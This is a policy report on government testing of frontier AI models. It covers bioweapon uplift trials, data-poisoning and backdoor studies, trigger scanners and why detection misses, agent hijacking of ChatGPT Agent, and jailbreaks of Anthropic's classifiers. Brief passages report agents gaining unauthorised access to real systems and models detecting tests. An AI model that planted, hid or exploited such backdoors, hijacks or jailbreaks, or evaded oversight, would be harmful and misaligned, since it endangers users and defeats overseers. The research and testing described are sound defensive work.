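The uncertainty is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models doubled the odds of success, about nine or ten people in the group with models would be expected to finish, but with so few successes overall, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that effect. The result rules out a huge benefit from the models of that summer but is consistent with a modest one.

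Several of the other results hint at an advantage for people with models. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the task was to keep human cells alive, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the estimate does not rule out a slight disadvantage.

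The records of participants' questions help explain why the models were not more useful. In one task, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that a beginner is unlikely to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

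The effects in the three studies that compared people with and without a model are easier to compare as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is

odds ratio = odds with a model / odds without a model

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. The figures for chemistry and for laboratory work below follow from the published percentages:

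| Participants and task | Without a model | With a model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, biology on a computer | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 |
| Chemistry graduates, DualChem | about 32% | about 48% | 2.0 |
| Beginners, laboratory work | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The tasks, participants and models differed, so the table cannot show exactly how much less models help with laboratory work than with written tasks. It still suggests that a government should be cautious about using a written test to infer how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

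The laboratory result may not apply to the models of late 2026. The trial began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. Models have since become better at difficult biology questions, and users may have become better at questioning them. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

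The trial also tested only beginners, in a laboratory already equipped for them. Someone with more training might recognise a model's mistakes and benefit more from its good suggestions. But a person acting alone would first have to obtain the equipment and materials, a step the trial left out.

The laboratory work alone took eight weeks and the results came out six months later, so CAISI could hardly run a trial like this before a launch. It might be more practical to run long trials on released models and use quicker tests to check whether a new model is much better than the ones in the last trial.

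### The developers' thresholds

Developers have to decide what safeguards a model needs without waiting for such trials. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing a new weapon.

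Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model, "with some uncertainty", above the first threshold and below the second. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for each. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

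The laboratory trial cannot show that these judgements were wrong, because its interval reaches up to 2.62. It also measured an average over beginners, whereas a developer has to worry about the few most capable users as well. The apparent conflict is sharpest for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, which announced a High rating on 17 July 2025, while the trial's participants were still at work. But OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the launch as High, a precaution that does not require proof that the model helps.

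The trial is still a reason to ask what evidence a rating is based on. A developer that relies mainly on written tests may be overestimating how much a beginner could do. Adding unnecessary safeguards is the less harmful mistake, although it does hinder biologists and chemists whose ordinary questions go unanswered.

The higher threshold, CB-2, is more contentious because models are getting closer to it and its wording has changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the definition once focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The version in force by the time of Claude Opus 4.8 requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

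In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the older definition, that might have been enough to reach the threshold.

Mowshowitz agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its mind. He was not convinced that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise accepts Anthropic's conclusion about the earlier model but criticises the process. Anthropic had let outside organisations examine other risks, but it disclosed no outside check of the biological and chemical findings.

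SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how such a check can find a problem before a model's launch. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, and SecureBio reported its first findings four days later. In one test, it asked the model to help get dangerous genetic material past the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the outer filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

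### What the government knows

Private testers can do a lot, but some of the most relevant knowledge belongs to governments. The United States ran a biological weapons programme until 1969 and finished destroying its declared chemical weapons only in 2023. Its intelligence agencies follow what other states and terrorist groups are trying to do. Specialists with security clearances may therefore know where earlier attempts failed and which steps have become easier.

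Evaluators need that kind of knowledge to interpret a test result. A model might do badly on average and still solve the one problem that stops most attackers, or do very well on questions whose answers have been in textbooks for decades. An AI company's scientists can make informed guesses about which problems stop attackers. CAISI can ask specialists at the agencies in its TRAINS Taskforce, provided the testing is done somewhere they are allowed to discuss the subject.

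Tests that draw on the same knowledge are kept secret, partly because of classification law and partly because they could help attackers. A question about the step that stops attackers would tell them where to concentrate their effort, and a correct answer would help them more. Even a published score on a narrow enough topic could show them which model to use. Companies also withhold material, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the scope of its redactions.

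Unlike the results of CAISI's public hacking benchmarks, the findings of a secret test can't be checked by outsiders, who wouldn't know if the test was too easy or the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. A company could face pressure to delay a launch because of evidence it may not see in full, and the public could be reassured by a result based on a few people's opinions. Anthropic's public account gave the researchers who reviewed Mythos 5.1 enough information to question how many experts had taken part and how much computing power the model had been given.

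The objection is strong, but much of what outsiders would need is not dangerous to publish. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to weigh the risks of publication, and the board approved a paper with the full design and statistics. Without publishing any test questions, CAISI could disclose whether a finding came from written questions, expert judgement or a trial with people, how many people took part and how uncertain the result was. The review of Mythos 5.1 proposes that an independent assessor see the evidence that remains unpublished and state its conclusions publicly, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports. For a government test, the assessor would need a security clearance, and the agency that ran the test would probably have a say in who got one.

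## Checking for compromised training data and hidden behaviour

Tests for hacking and weapons concern what a user might get a model to do. Data poisoning is a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with the training data and the user may be the victim. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger such as an odd phrase in the text the model reads. A model with a backdoor might write secure code for months until it reads the trigger, then start adding flaws that the attacker can exploit.

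The usual safeguards give little protection against this, because the user of a backdoored model may have asked for something innocent.

### How bad material gets in

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anthropic points out that anyone can publish a page that might end up in that text. An attacker does not need their own website, since many sites let visitors add content. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the steps by which such content reaches the training data. A crawler must collect the page, software must extract the text, and the developer's filters must let it through.

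In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn the model into a helpful assistant. Outsiders have less access to these examples, but contractors often supply some of them, and an attacker could infiltrate a contractor.

A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because they almost never contain the trigger for its hidden behaviour. Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is very short. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 possible one-token triggers, about a billion two-token triggers and about 33 trillion three-token triggers.

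### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a large experiment on data poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean a vast number of documents. The researchers found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share.

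The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights in a model). They used proportionally more text for larger models, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

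The researchers tried to plant a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish on reading the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

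The same pattern appeared in post-training, where the researchers trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

This doesn't mean that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial model. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, which a real attacker usually can't do. Anthropic considers getting that access the main obstacle for attackers, and notes that anyone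 certain of getting one page in could make that page longer.

### Later results on agents

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 later attempts to plant more dangerous behaviour, by training a small model to misuse its software tools when it meets a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack needed more of them. It never succeeded with fewer than 750 and succeeded often only from about 1,000. These figures are only roughly comparable with the earlier 250, because the poisoned examples went into a later stage of training and the researchers counted only backdoors that worked at least 90% of the time.

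Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up the question of post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion tokens, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. On reading the trigger, an agent was supposed to run a command of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave each agent every test prompt 32 times and counted a success if it obeyed at least once. With the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents, they got these success rates:

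| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that can occur naturally, such as part of a file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker has to plant | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries raises these figures a good deal. An agent that obeyed on only 8% of tries would obey at least once in 32 about 93% of the time, if the tries were independent. The measure is still reasonable, since a real agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the 2025 study contained. The attack on the largest model still worked occasionally with only 500,000 poisoned tokens.

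So clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor, at least from small models. The increase with model size is worrying, but results from three models of up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence about a frontier model.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the attacker's command.

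### Searching with remote access only

Testers who have only remote access cannot look inside the model, so their obvious method is to try many possible triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to compare ways of finding the trigger. In one test they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The true trigger stood out in the ranking wherever the backdoor worked well.

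This is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. Testers would probably recognise a trigger if they tried it, but they would first need a way to find it. They would also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, as Hughes and colleagues did. Even testing the 24,000 entries on the list requires about 3.6 million answers per model.

Realistic trials may be more likely to find a trigger that occurs naturally. A government tester could let an agent work on a copy of an agency's files, including the names and folders an attacker might have chosen as triggers. If the agent showed no hidden behaviour, that would be reassuring about those files but would provide little evidence about any others.

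Testing only a reduced-safeguard version could miss some backdoors. Many of the models in *ToxScreen* had a backdoor that switched off their refusals, and testers would see no change from triggering it in a model that no longer refuses anything. Hughes and colleagues also found that poisoning could make a model unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which might alert testers who never find the trigger. Testers would miss that clue too if the developer had already removed the safeguards. CAISI would therefore need the normal version as well to search for backdoors.

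### Microsoft's scanner

With the weights, testers can also record what happens inside the model and use methods that a company's programming interface does not allow. Access to the weights does not solve the problem on its own. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that use the weights to find the trigger, the text that produces the unwanted behaviour, but all three found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

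Microsoft's AI Red Team took another approach. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A model can therefore give away its own trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the resulting text closely resembles the poisoned examples.
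2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It scores pieces of those strings by how strongly they disturb the model, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

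A low score suggests that the candidate string is a trigger. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. Attention measures how much the model connects the rest of the prompt with the candidate string. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely, and a trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes it towards zero because only one token is then likely. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The full formula also includes corrections, for example for strings that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

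The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about one in five. That uncertainty matters most to a service that scans thousands of models, because a centre that tests a few could investigate each alarm by hand.

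The scanner also did better than two rival methods on the 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, catching 83% while the others caught 77% and 42%. Microsoft ran the comparison itself, but its scanner had the harder task, because one rival method assumes a fixed reply and the other must be given the harmful behaviour in advance.

### What the scanner can miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's main limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a model that testers can reach only through an API. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The researchers planted their test backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, so the detection rates may not apply to backdoors introduced during pretraining.

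The trigger may not be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to a topic, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a publicly available trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models whose backdoors respond to a type of task, although text from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes backdoors that respond to the position of text regardless of its wording, so there is no suspicious phrase to find.

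Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal signals separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors in those models were harmless and only switched the language. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites similarly good results for detecting when a model is about to misbehave, but warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known detector. Such monitoring can flag a trigger when it appears, so it is less useful in a short test where the trigger never comes up.

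### What a check of the training data would take

Looking for the poison itself requires a different kind of access. In its overview of defences, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that remove suspicious examples from the training set before training, and others that examine the finished model using its weights and a small set of clean data. A thorough check of an American developer's model would need:

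- the text and other material that the developer actually used, from both pretraining and post-training, since a list of sources would not reveal a poisoned page on a respectable site;
- records of where each part came from, when the developer collected it and who could have altered it;
- the weights, so that testers could try out suspicious strings and look for their effects inside the model;
- enough time and computing power, probably on the developer's own premises, because the datasets are huge and commercially valuable.

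Testers would have to search the training data by computer, because reading samples would not be enough. In the 2025 study's largest dataset, about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. Someone who read 10,000 random passages, each as long as a poisoned document, would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any poisoned text. A computer search can find gibberish fairly easily, but many of the documents that Hu and colleagues planted read like ordinary technical writing.

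Access to the training data would still help a great deal, because testers could collect unusual strings that recur in it and try each one on the model, instead of guessing at possible triggers. An insider could defeat this by deleting the poisoned files after training, so records of who changed what would matter as much as the data.

### How far the agreements cover this

There is no public evidence that CAISI has this access at any American developer. NIST did not mention training data, backdoors or weights in its announcement. CAISI used cloud services to reach the American models for the hacking scores it published in July 2026, and that level of access is not enough to run Microsoft's scanner. The closest thing to evidence of wider access is the Google spokesperson's unexplained promise of "data".

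The June 2025 mandate mentions backdoors only in connection with adversaries' AI systems, and the scanner is better suited to checking those systems. CAISI could scan Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. But the scanner's published tests only cover models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the leading Chinese models are many times larger.

Microsoft said its work with CAISI on adversarial testing under the May agreement "builds on" its Red Team's research and tools for detecting compromised models. It did not name a paper, but the description fits the scanner it had published three months earlier. Microsoft and CAISI plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for evaluating AI systems. The datasets are for testing, and Microsoft did not offer to open its training data or promise that CAISI would scan its models. The agreement therefore seems to include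 research on detecting backdoors, but it may or may not include a search for them in Microsoft's own models. Nothing public suggests that Google DeepMind or xAI agreed to either.

A separate, voluntary accord signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 could bring outsiders closer to the training process. Its six signatories include Google and xAI but not Microsoft. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls on models during training and for an independent outsider to check that the controls work. An auditor could reasonably ask how a company protects its training data, but the article mentions neither such a check nor any role for CAISI in the audits.

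## After release: new tests, fixes and shared best practices

The May 2026 agreements also provide for assessment after release. What people can do with a model keeps changing after launch, even if the model is the same one CAISI tested beforehand. Developers connect it to browsers, mailboxes and company files, users share better ways of prompting it, and people who want to misuse it look for gaps in its safeguards. New tools alone can raise a model's abilities, as the DNA software did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

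In March 2026, CAISI made its own case for testing models after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue that laboratory tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, that a model may respond differently to the same input, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. They add that a product includes other components besides the model, such as servers, tools and classifiers, which give attackers more targets.

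Tests before release can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves badly in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the released product handles ten million conversations a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

### What testers can do after a launch

After a launch, testers can spend months attacking the complete product, with the filters and tools that customers get. They can repeat a test when the developer ships an update or says it has fixed a fault, and they can run long trials with people. They can also start quickly, as CAISI and its British counterpart did when they tested Kimi K3 less than two weeks after Moonshot released it. But attackers have the product too, and may find a flaw first.

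CAISI also helps test AI products when the government buys them. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, under which CAISI helps evaluate AI for the agency's USAi platform.

Governments have a harder time seeing how people use a product. Rao and colleagues describe six kinds of monitoring, which check whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, is clear to its users, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules and benefits people at large. An outsider can test resistance to attack by attacking the system, but CAISI would need the company's usage records for much of the rest. Their report, which draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers, lists a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents among the main obstacles.

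The agreements "support information-sharing", which could help, but NIST did not say whether this includes usage records or incident reports. Rao and colleagues treat who should monitor, how often and by what methods as open questions. "Post-deployment assessment" therefore has no standard meaning, so outsiders cannot tell from the term what the companies agreed to.

### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

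On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts remain the best public evidence of what such testing leads to.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after its release in July.

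CAISI found two traditional software flaws that nobody had reported before. It at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and posed as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

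CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were harmless, but OpenAI's own text attributes that view to CAISI. If OpenAI is right, CAISI's testers corrected their own mistake by continuing to investigate. A team with only a week might well have stopped at its first conclusion.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but they may have been in the public product for some time before that. OpenAI did not say whether anyone else had found them. It also did not say how it fixed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked this one route or made the agent harder to hijack in general.

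### Months of work on safeguards

The other half of OpenAI's account covers UK AISI's testing of the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts and let the testers read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations.

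UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. Several of the faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI didn't say how long any of the repairs took. It wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, or sorted them by urgency, so it may not have fixed them all.

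OpenAI said that by the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the safeguards on many different requests. But developing one took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of it with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic did not say which centre found which. It gave these examples:

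| Kind of weakness | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Misleading text could make the classifiers miss harmful content | Patched the flaw |
| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers | Redesigned the structure of the safeguards |
| The classifiers missed some requests in coded form | Improved detection |
| Attackers could tailor disguises to Anthropic's particular defences | Made targeted changes to the filters |
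| An automated system could turn a weak attack into a strong one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

The redesign is the most telling of these. Anthropic chose it after concluding that related attacks would still work if it blocked only the jailbreak the testers had shown it. A redesign takes far more effort than a patch, and no agreement is known to have required it. Anthropic didn't publish repair times either, so the public knows how long repairs took only for ChatGPT Agent.

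Both companies gave the testers help that an ordinary attacker would not have. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones, while watching the classifiers' scores for each attempt. A long list of flaws found this way partly reflects good access, so a company with no published flaws does not necessarily have better safeguards.

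### What the cases say about voluntary improvements

NIST's phrase "voluntary product improvements" seems to describe this kind of exchange, in which a company may respond to a report with a patch, further training or a redesign. In every case that OpenAI and Anthropic described in detail, they had acted on the report or were still doing so. But they chose which cases to describe, and a company that decided a repair was too expensive would have little reason to publish a post about it.

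The testers have confirmed the work only in outline. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI's work with UK AISI led to "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does much the same. The companies, CAISI and UK AISI all benefit if people think the work went well, and no independent party has publicly checked how serious the flaws were or whether the fixes held.

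The accounts are still fairly credible because some of the details are unflattering. A company that only wanted good publicity would not need to reveal that an attacker could have impersonated its customers or that its main defence against jailbreaks needed rebuilding.

UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) says the institute found that safeguards had improved, but that it could still get past those of every system it tested and that the level of protection varied between companies. This fits the two accounts, in which each round of repairs made the next attack harder without preventing it.

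Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not seem to have published a comparable account as of early December 2026. The closest equivalent for Google DeepMind is a research partnership with UK AISI that began in late 2025. It provides for shared data and joint papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, but UK AISI did not describe any faults that it found and the company fixed.

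The three companies' silence is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts more than a year after signing their first memoranda in August 2024. At the same pace, the new signatories would publish theirs around the end of May 2027.

### Microsoft's two agreements

Microsoft plans to work with CAISI on adversarial assessments, which it compares to checking whether a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes work under stress. It wants to make these assessments more systematic and easier to reproduce through "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows".

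Microsoft did not define "framework", "dataset" or "workflow". In testing, a framework usually sets out what to test and what counts as a failure, a dataset supplies the inputs, and a workflow fixes the steps and tools so that a second team can repeat the test. At present, results depend a good deal on which team attacks the product. If one team finds five flaws in a product and another finds none in a rival's, the first product may be worse or the first team may be better. Shared methods would make results easier to compare.

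Microsoft would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be helping to write tests that CAISI might later use on Microsoft's models and its competitors'. CAISI could reduce the problem by developing the method with Microsoft but keeping some of the test data to itself, much as Scale AI keeps DualChem's data private.

Microsoft's parallel agreement with UK AISI covers research on evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. It also covers what Microsoft calls societal resilience, including how conversational AI deals with users in sensitive contexts. NIST's announcement of the American agreements has no equivalent, since its stated focus is national security.

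ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give both centres their tools before deployment. In its own statement, Microsoft announced only its own agreements with the British and American centres and did not promise access before release. Microsoft said it would apply what it learned to its products, but it does not appear to have published any of the lessons it promised to share.

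### Guidance on testing models

CAISI's mandate puts guidelines and best practices first among its jobs, and its work with developers has informed them. On 30 January 2026 it published a draft on automated benchmarks, tests in which a program or another model scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft reflects CAISI's experience evaluating frontier models with American companies. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and a British-coordinated guide published in July still cited the draft.

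That guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), comes from an international network of government AI institutes, and it adopts three principles from the American draft:

- Comparability. Testers should score every model's answers in the same way. They need not give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. If they want to know the most a model can do, they should adapt the prompt and record each change.
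- External validity. The test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- Cost control. Testers should choose enough questions and repeat runs for a reliable result without exhausting their budget.

The network also advises testers to define what they are measuring before they start, avoid benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, and compare a sample of automated scores with human judgement. Little of this is new to specialists, but it would help a government buyer or a small testing firm avoid results that nobody can interpret.

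CAISI has published other guidance on evaluation, all of it voluntary. In an early 2026 report (introduced in NIST's *New Report*), CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory argue that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. CAISI does this when it combines many benchmark scores into one number. In August NIST published a draft of a broader framework for evaluating AI in different fields and took comments until 6 October (NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

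The newest draft is the one most closely related to the weapons tests under the May agreements. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, opened the draft for comment until 22 February 2027. Common practices would be useful because uplift studies differ so much in their participants, tasks and comparisons, but CAISI will not finish them until at least nine months after the agreements.

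In January 2025, just before the change of president, the AI Safety Institute published a second draft of guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments. CAISI's news list still showed no final version in early December 2026.

### What the international network has agreed

The United States convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Like CAISI, it has since dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation,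 reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

CAISI hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later the members published eight points of agreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. They agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They could not agree on how much to disclose when a method might itself be dangerous, or on how to test a whole product rather than a model.

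UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as weapons questions and jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly calls for outside evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. CAISI could publish most of this information about its tests of American models without revealing any dangerous questions.

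The July guide does not cover tests of safeguards, agents or human uplift, which are three of the most important kinds of test for CAISI's work with the companies. The members do not yet have shared guidance on these tests, but they plan to cover agents next.

### Guidance on securing agents

American work on agents is further along, at least on paper. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that on 12 January 2026 CAISI asked industry, academics and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely. NIST then began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury describes it as part of a growing federal focus on identity management, security controls and the ability of different agents to work together.

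Events soon made the subject more urgent. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In August, MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the agents that acted against real people in UK AISI's hacking tests ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

In October CAISI, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They apply to government testers as much as to companies, and gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the agencies advise organisations to:

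- give an agent only the data and tools that its task requires, and tell it clearly where the task ends;
- limit its network access, if possible to a list of approved addresses, and monitor the connection;
- build a way to stop it quickly;
- expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up often;
- test these controls in advance, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

The agencies also want organisations to notify the government after an incident, coordinate with anyone affected and share information publicly. That goes further than NIST's announcement of the May agreements, which did not mention incidents. But this is only advice, and it is too recent to know how many companies follow it. More advice will probably follow, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists updating NIST's general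 guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

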